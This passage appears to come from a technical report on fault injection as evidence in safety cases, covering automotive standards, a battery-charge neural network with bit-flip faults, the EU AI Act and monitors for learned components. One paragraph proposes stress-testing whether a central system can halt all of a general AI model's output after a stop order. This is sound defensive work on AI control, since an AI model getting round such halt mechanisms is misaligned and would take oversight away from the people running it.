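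Abbaspour and colleagues wrote some example requirements for the hands-off function. The numbers are theirs, not the standard's, but several would make good fault-injection tests:

- The accuracy of the motorway detection must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres.
- If a sensor delivers no valid data for more than 200 milliseconds, the system must change how much weight it gives each sensor.
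- If the system's confidence then stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds, the car must limit its speed and alert the driver.

Another of their requirements shows how easily such numbers can conflict. The detector must be right at least 99% of the time and make at most one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications per second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 mistakes. A tester who checked only the accuracy figure could pass a detector that was far too unreliable.

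UL 4600 applies to products that operate without human supervision, such as self-driving cars, and is built around the safety case. In 2021, Zizyte and colleagues wrote that the standard required both fault injection and monitoring during operation, but did not require using one to check the other. These requirements are firmer than the recommendations in ISO 26262. However, UL says the standard prescribes the topics of the safety case without setting pass marks or acceptable levels of risk, so developers have to choose their own threshold for fault injection results and defend that choice.

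### Assessing an AI battery gauge

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) works through how an independent assessor could apply ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together. Its example is a neural network that estimates the charge remaining in an electric car's battery. The most severe hazard arises when the estimate is too low, because the car may then overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

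In the proposed design, a simple monitor without AI uses the battery's voltage and temperature to decide whether to block the network's estimate. The assessor can therefore judge the monitor by the established methods of ISO 26262 and the network by those of ISO/PAS 8800.

The researchers injected faults into the network's voltage, current and temperature inputs. The computer stores each input as a 64-bit number. In each experiment, the researchers held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. They left out the first two bits because faults there could have made the program stop with an error instead of changing the estimate. That left 62 bits in each of the three inputs, and two possible values for each bit, for a total of 372 faults. The researchers compared the resulting estimates with those from undamaged data.

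Some faults caused large errors. Voltage faults caused the largest, followed by current and then temperature faults. The effect also depended on how full the battery was. A voltage bit stuck at 1 had its largest effect below about 44% charge, and a current bit stuck at 1 had its largest effect above about 73%.

The storage format explains this pattern. The inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a few of each number's bits hold the exponent, which sets its size. A fault that sticks the last exponent bit at 1 doubles any value between 0.5 and 1, but has no effect on a value between 0.25 and 0.5, where that bit is already 1. The same fault can therefore be harmless for half of a journey and then cause errors. A test that covered only a full battery would have missed the worst voltage faults.

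The size of the change in an input was a poor predictor of how much the estimate changed. Sticking bits at 0 distorted the temperature more than it distorted the other inputs, but the temperature faults changed the estimate least, probably because the network gives temperature little weight.

The network does not tolerate these faults by itself, so the claim that the battery is safe has to rest on the monitor. Skoglund and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Their results are evidence that the car needs a monitor, but they left testing the monitor to future work, so an assessor would still need evidence that it works.

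The assessor would also need to know whether the estimates were too high or too low, because only low estimates lead to the most severe hazard. The published measures don't distinguish between the two. The data also came from discharging batteries, whereas overcharging happens while the car is plugged in.

Some faults are also easier to catch than others. A simple range check would catch the faults that double a value, because they push it above 1, outside its normal range. Sticking one of the higher exponent bits at 0 shrinks the value almost to zero, which could pass for a very low but valid voltage. The network might then report an almost empty battery, which is an error in the dangerous direction. If the monitor reads the same damaged voltage, its check could be wrong too. The most useful next experiment would therefore put the fault into the voltage reading that the network and monitor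 share and record whether the monitor still blocks the estimate.

### The EU AI Act and AI developers

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, and may use redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

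The article doesn't mention fault injection or define how much resilience is enough. But a provider that has never tested its system with faulty input from another system will find it hard to show that the system is as resilient as possible.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, amended the Act. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

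Providers who follow official European standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development.

Cars come under these rules indirectly. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that Articles 102 to 109 of the Act require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account. Carmakers will therefore meet them mainly through vehicle regulations.

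Fault injection could also support a safety case for a general AI model. For example, a developer might claim that a central system can stop all of the model's output within one minute of a halt order. Testers could delay the order, block it from reaching one server, or overload the central system, and then measure how long the output continues.

### Learned components have no complete list of failures

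A traditional safety case lists the ways each component can fail and shows that the design controls each one. Critics object that nobody can write such a list for a learned component. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) supports this objection. The training data take the place of a specification and are always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. A car will also meet objects that did not exist when its developers trained it. A detector for unfamiliar objects helps but also makes mistakes, and the developers cannot check before release whether the unfamiliar objects in their tests resemble those on the road.

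*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an early attempt to deal with this, divided unknown inputs into those similar to known ones, such as a familiar street with added snow, and those that are not. It proposed that developers test the first kind and then argue that very few safety-relevant situations fall into the second. That argument needs evidence about how often vehicles encounter something new on the road, which the critics say is missing.

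The same work noted that trained models fit awkwardly with ISO 26262. Engineers can remove every software error they know about, so each failed test of a software unit counts as serious, but trained models almost always fail some tests. Engineers cannot prevent random hardware breakdowns, so they accept a very low rate of them. The calculation for the frozen camera takes this hardware approach, and a safety case for a learned component probably has to do so as well.

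The usual reply to the critics is that a safety case does not need to list the causes of failure if it can limit the consequences. A detector can fail internally in countless ways, but it affects the car only through the list of vehicles it sends to the planner. That list can omit a vehicle, include one that isn't there, put one in the wrong place or report one late, and a tester can inject all of these errors without knowing what would cause them.

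Even this small interface allows too many errors to test them all, so testing it is not enough on its own. A list of ten vehicles has 1,023 versions with at least one vehicle missing, and a new list arrives many times a second. The argument is much stronger if a monitor checks the car's behaviour while it drives. The monitor could brake whenever the lidar detects an obstacle within the stopping distance, whatever the planner commands. Testers can then inject the worst commands, such as full throttle towards a wall, and check that the monitor stops the car in time, so the safety claim no longer depends on a list of the planner's possible mistakes.

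When a safety case depends on a monitor instead of the component it watches, Skoglund and colleagues stress that the monitor has to be able to intervene in every failure mode of that component. Otherwise, the component keeps part of the responsibility for safety. The monitor also has to fail independently of the component. If it prevents 90% of the hazards from frozen camera images, the hazard rate falls from 2 in 100,000 per hour to 2 in a million per hour. If it relies on the same frozen camera, it may prevent none of them.

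The reply works best where a simple measurement can detect the danger, such as the distance to a wall or the temperature of a battery. No such measurement exists for the triage assistant. If it rates patients as urgent, soon or routine, it can make only six mistakes, and a tester can easily inject all six. But a monitor cannot tell that "routine" is wrong unless it also assesses the patient, and a second language model might misjudge the same patients, so the critics are right that testing the interface does not bound the harm in this case.

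The practice could still limit what the assistant can do. For example, a nurse could set every patient's place in the queue, and the assistant could move patients forward but never back. A missed emergency would then wait no longer than it would have without the assistant, unless the assistant moved so many others forward that they took the day's last appointments. A tester should therefore also inject a fault that makes the assistant move too many patients forward.
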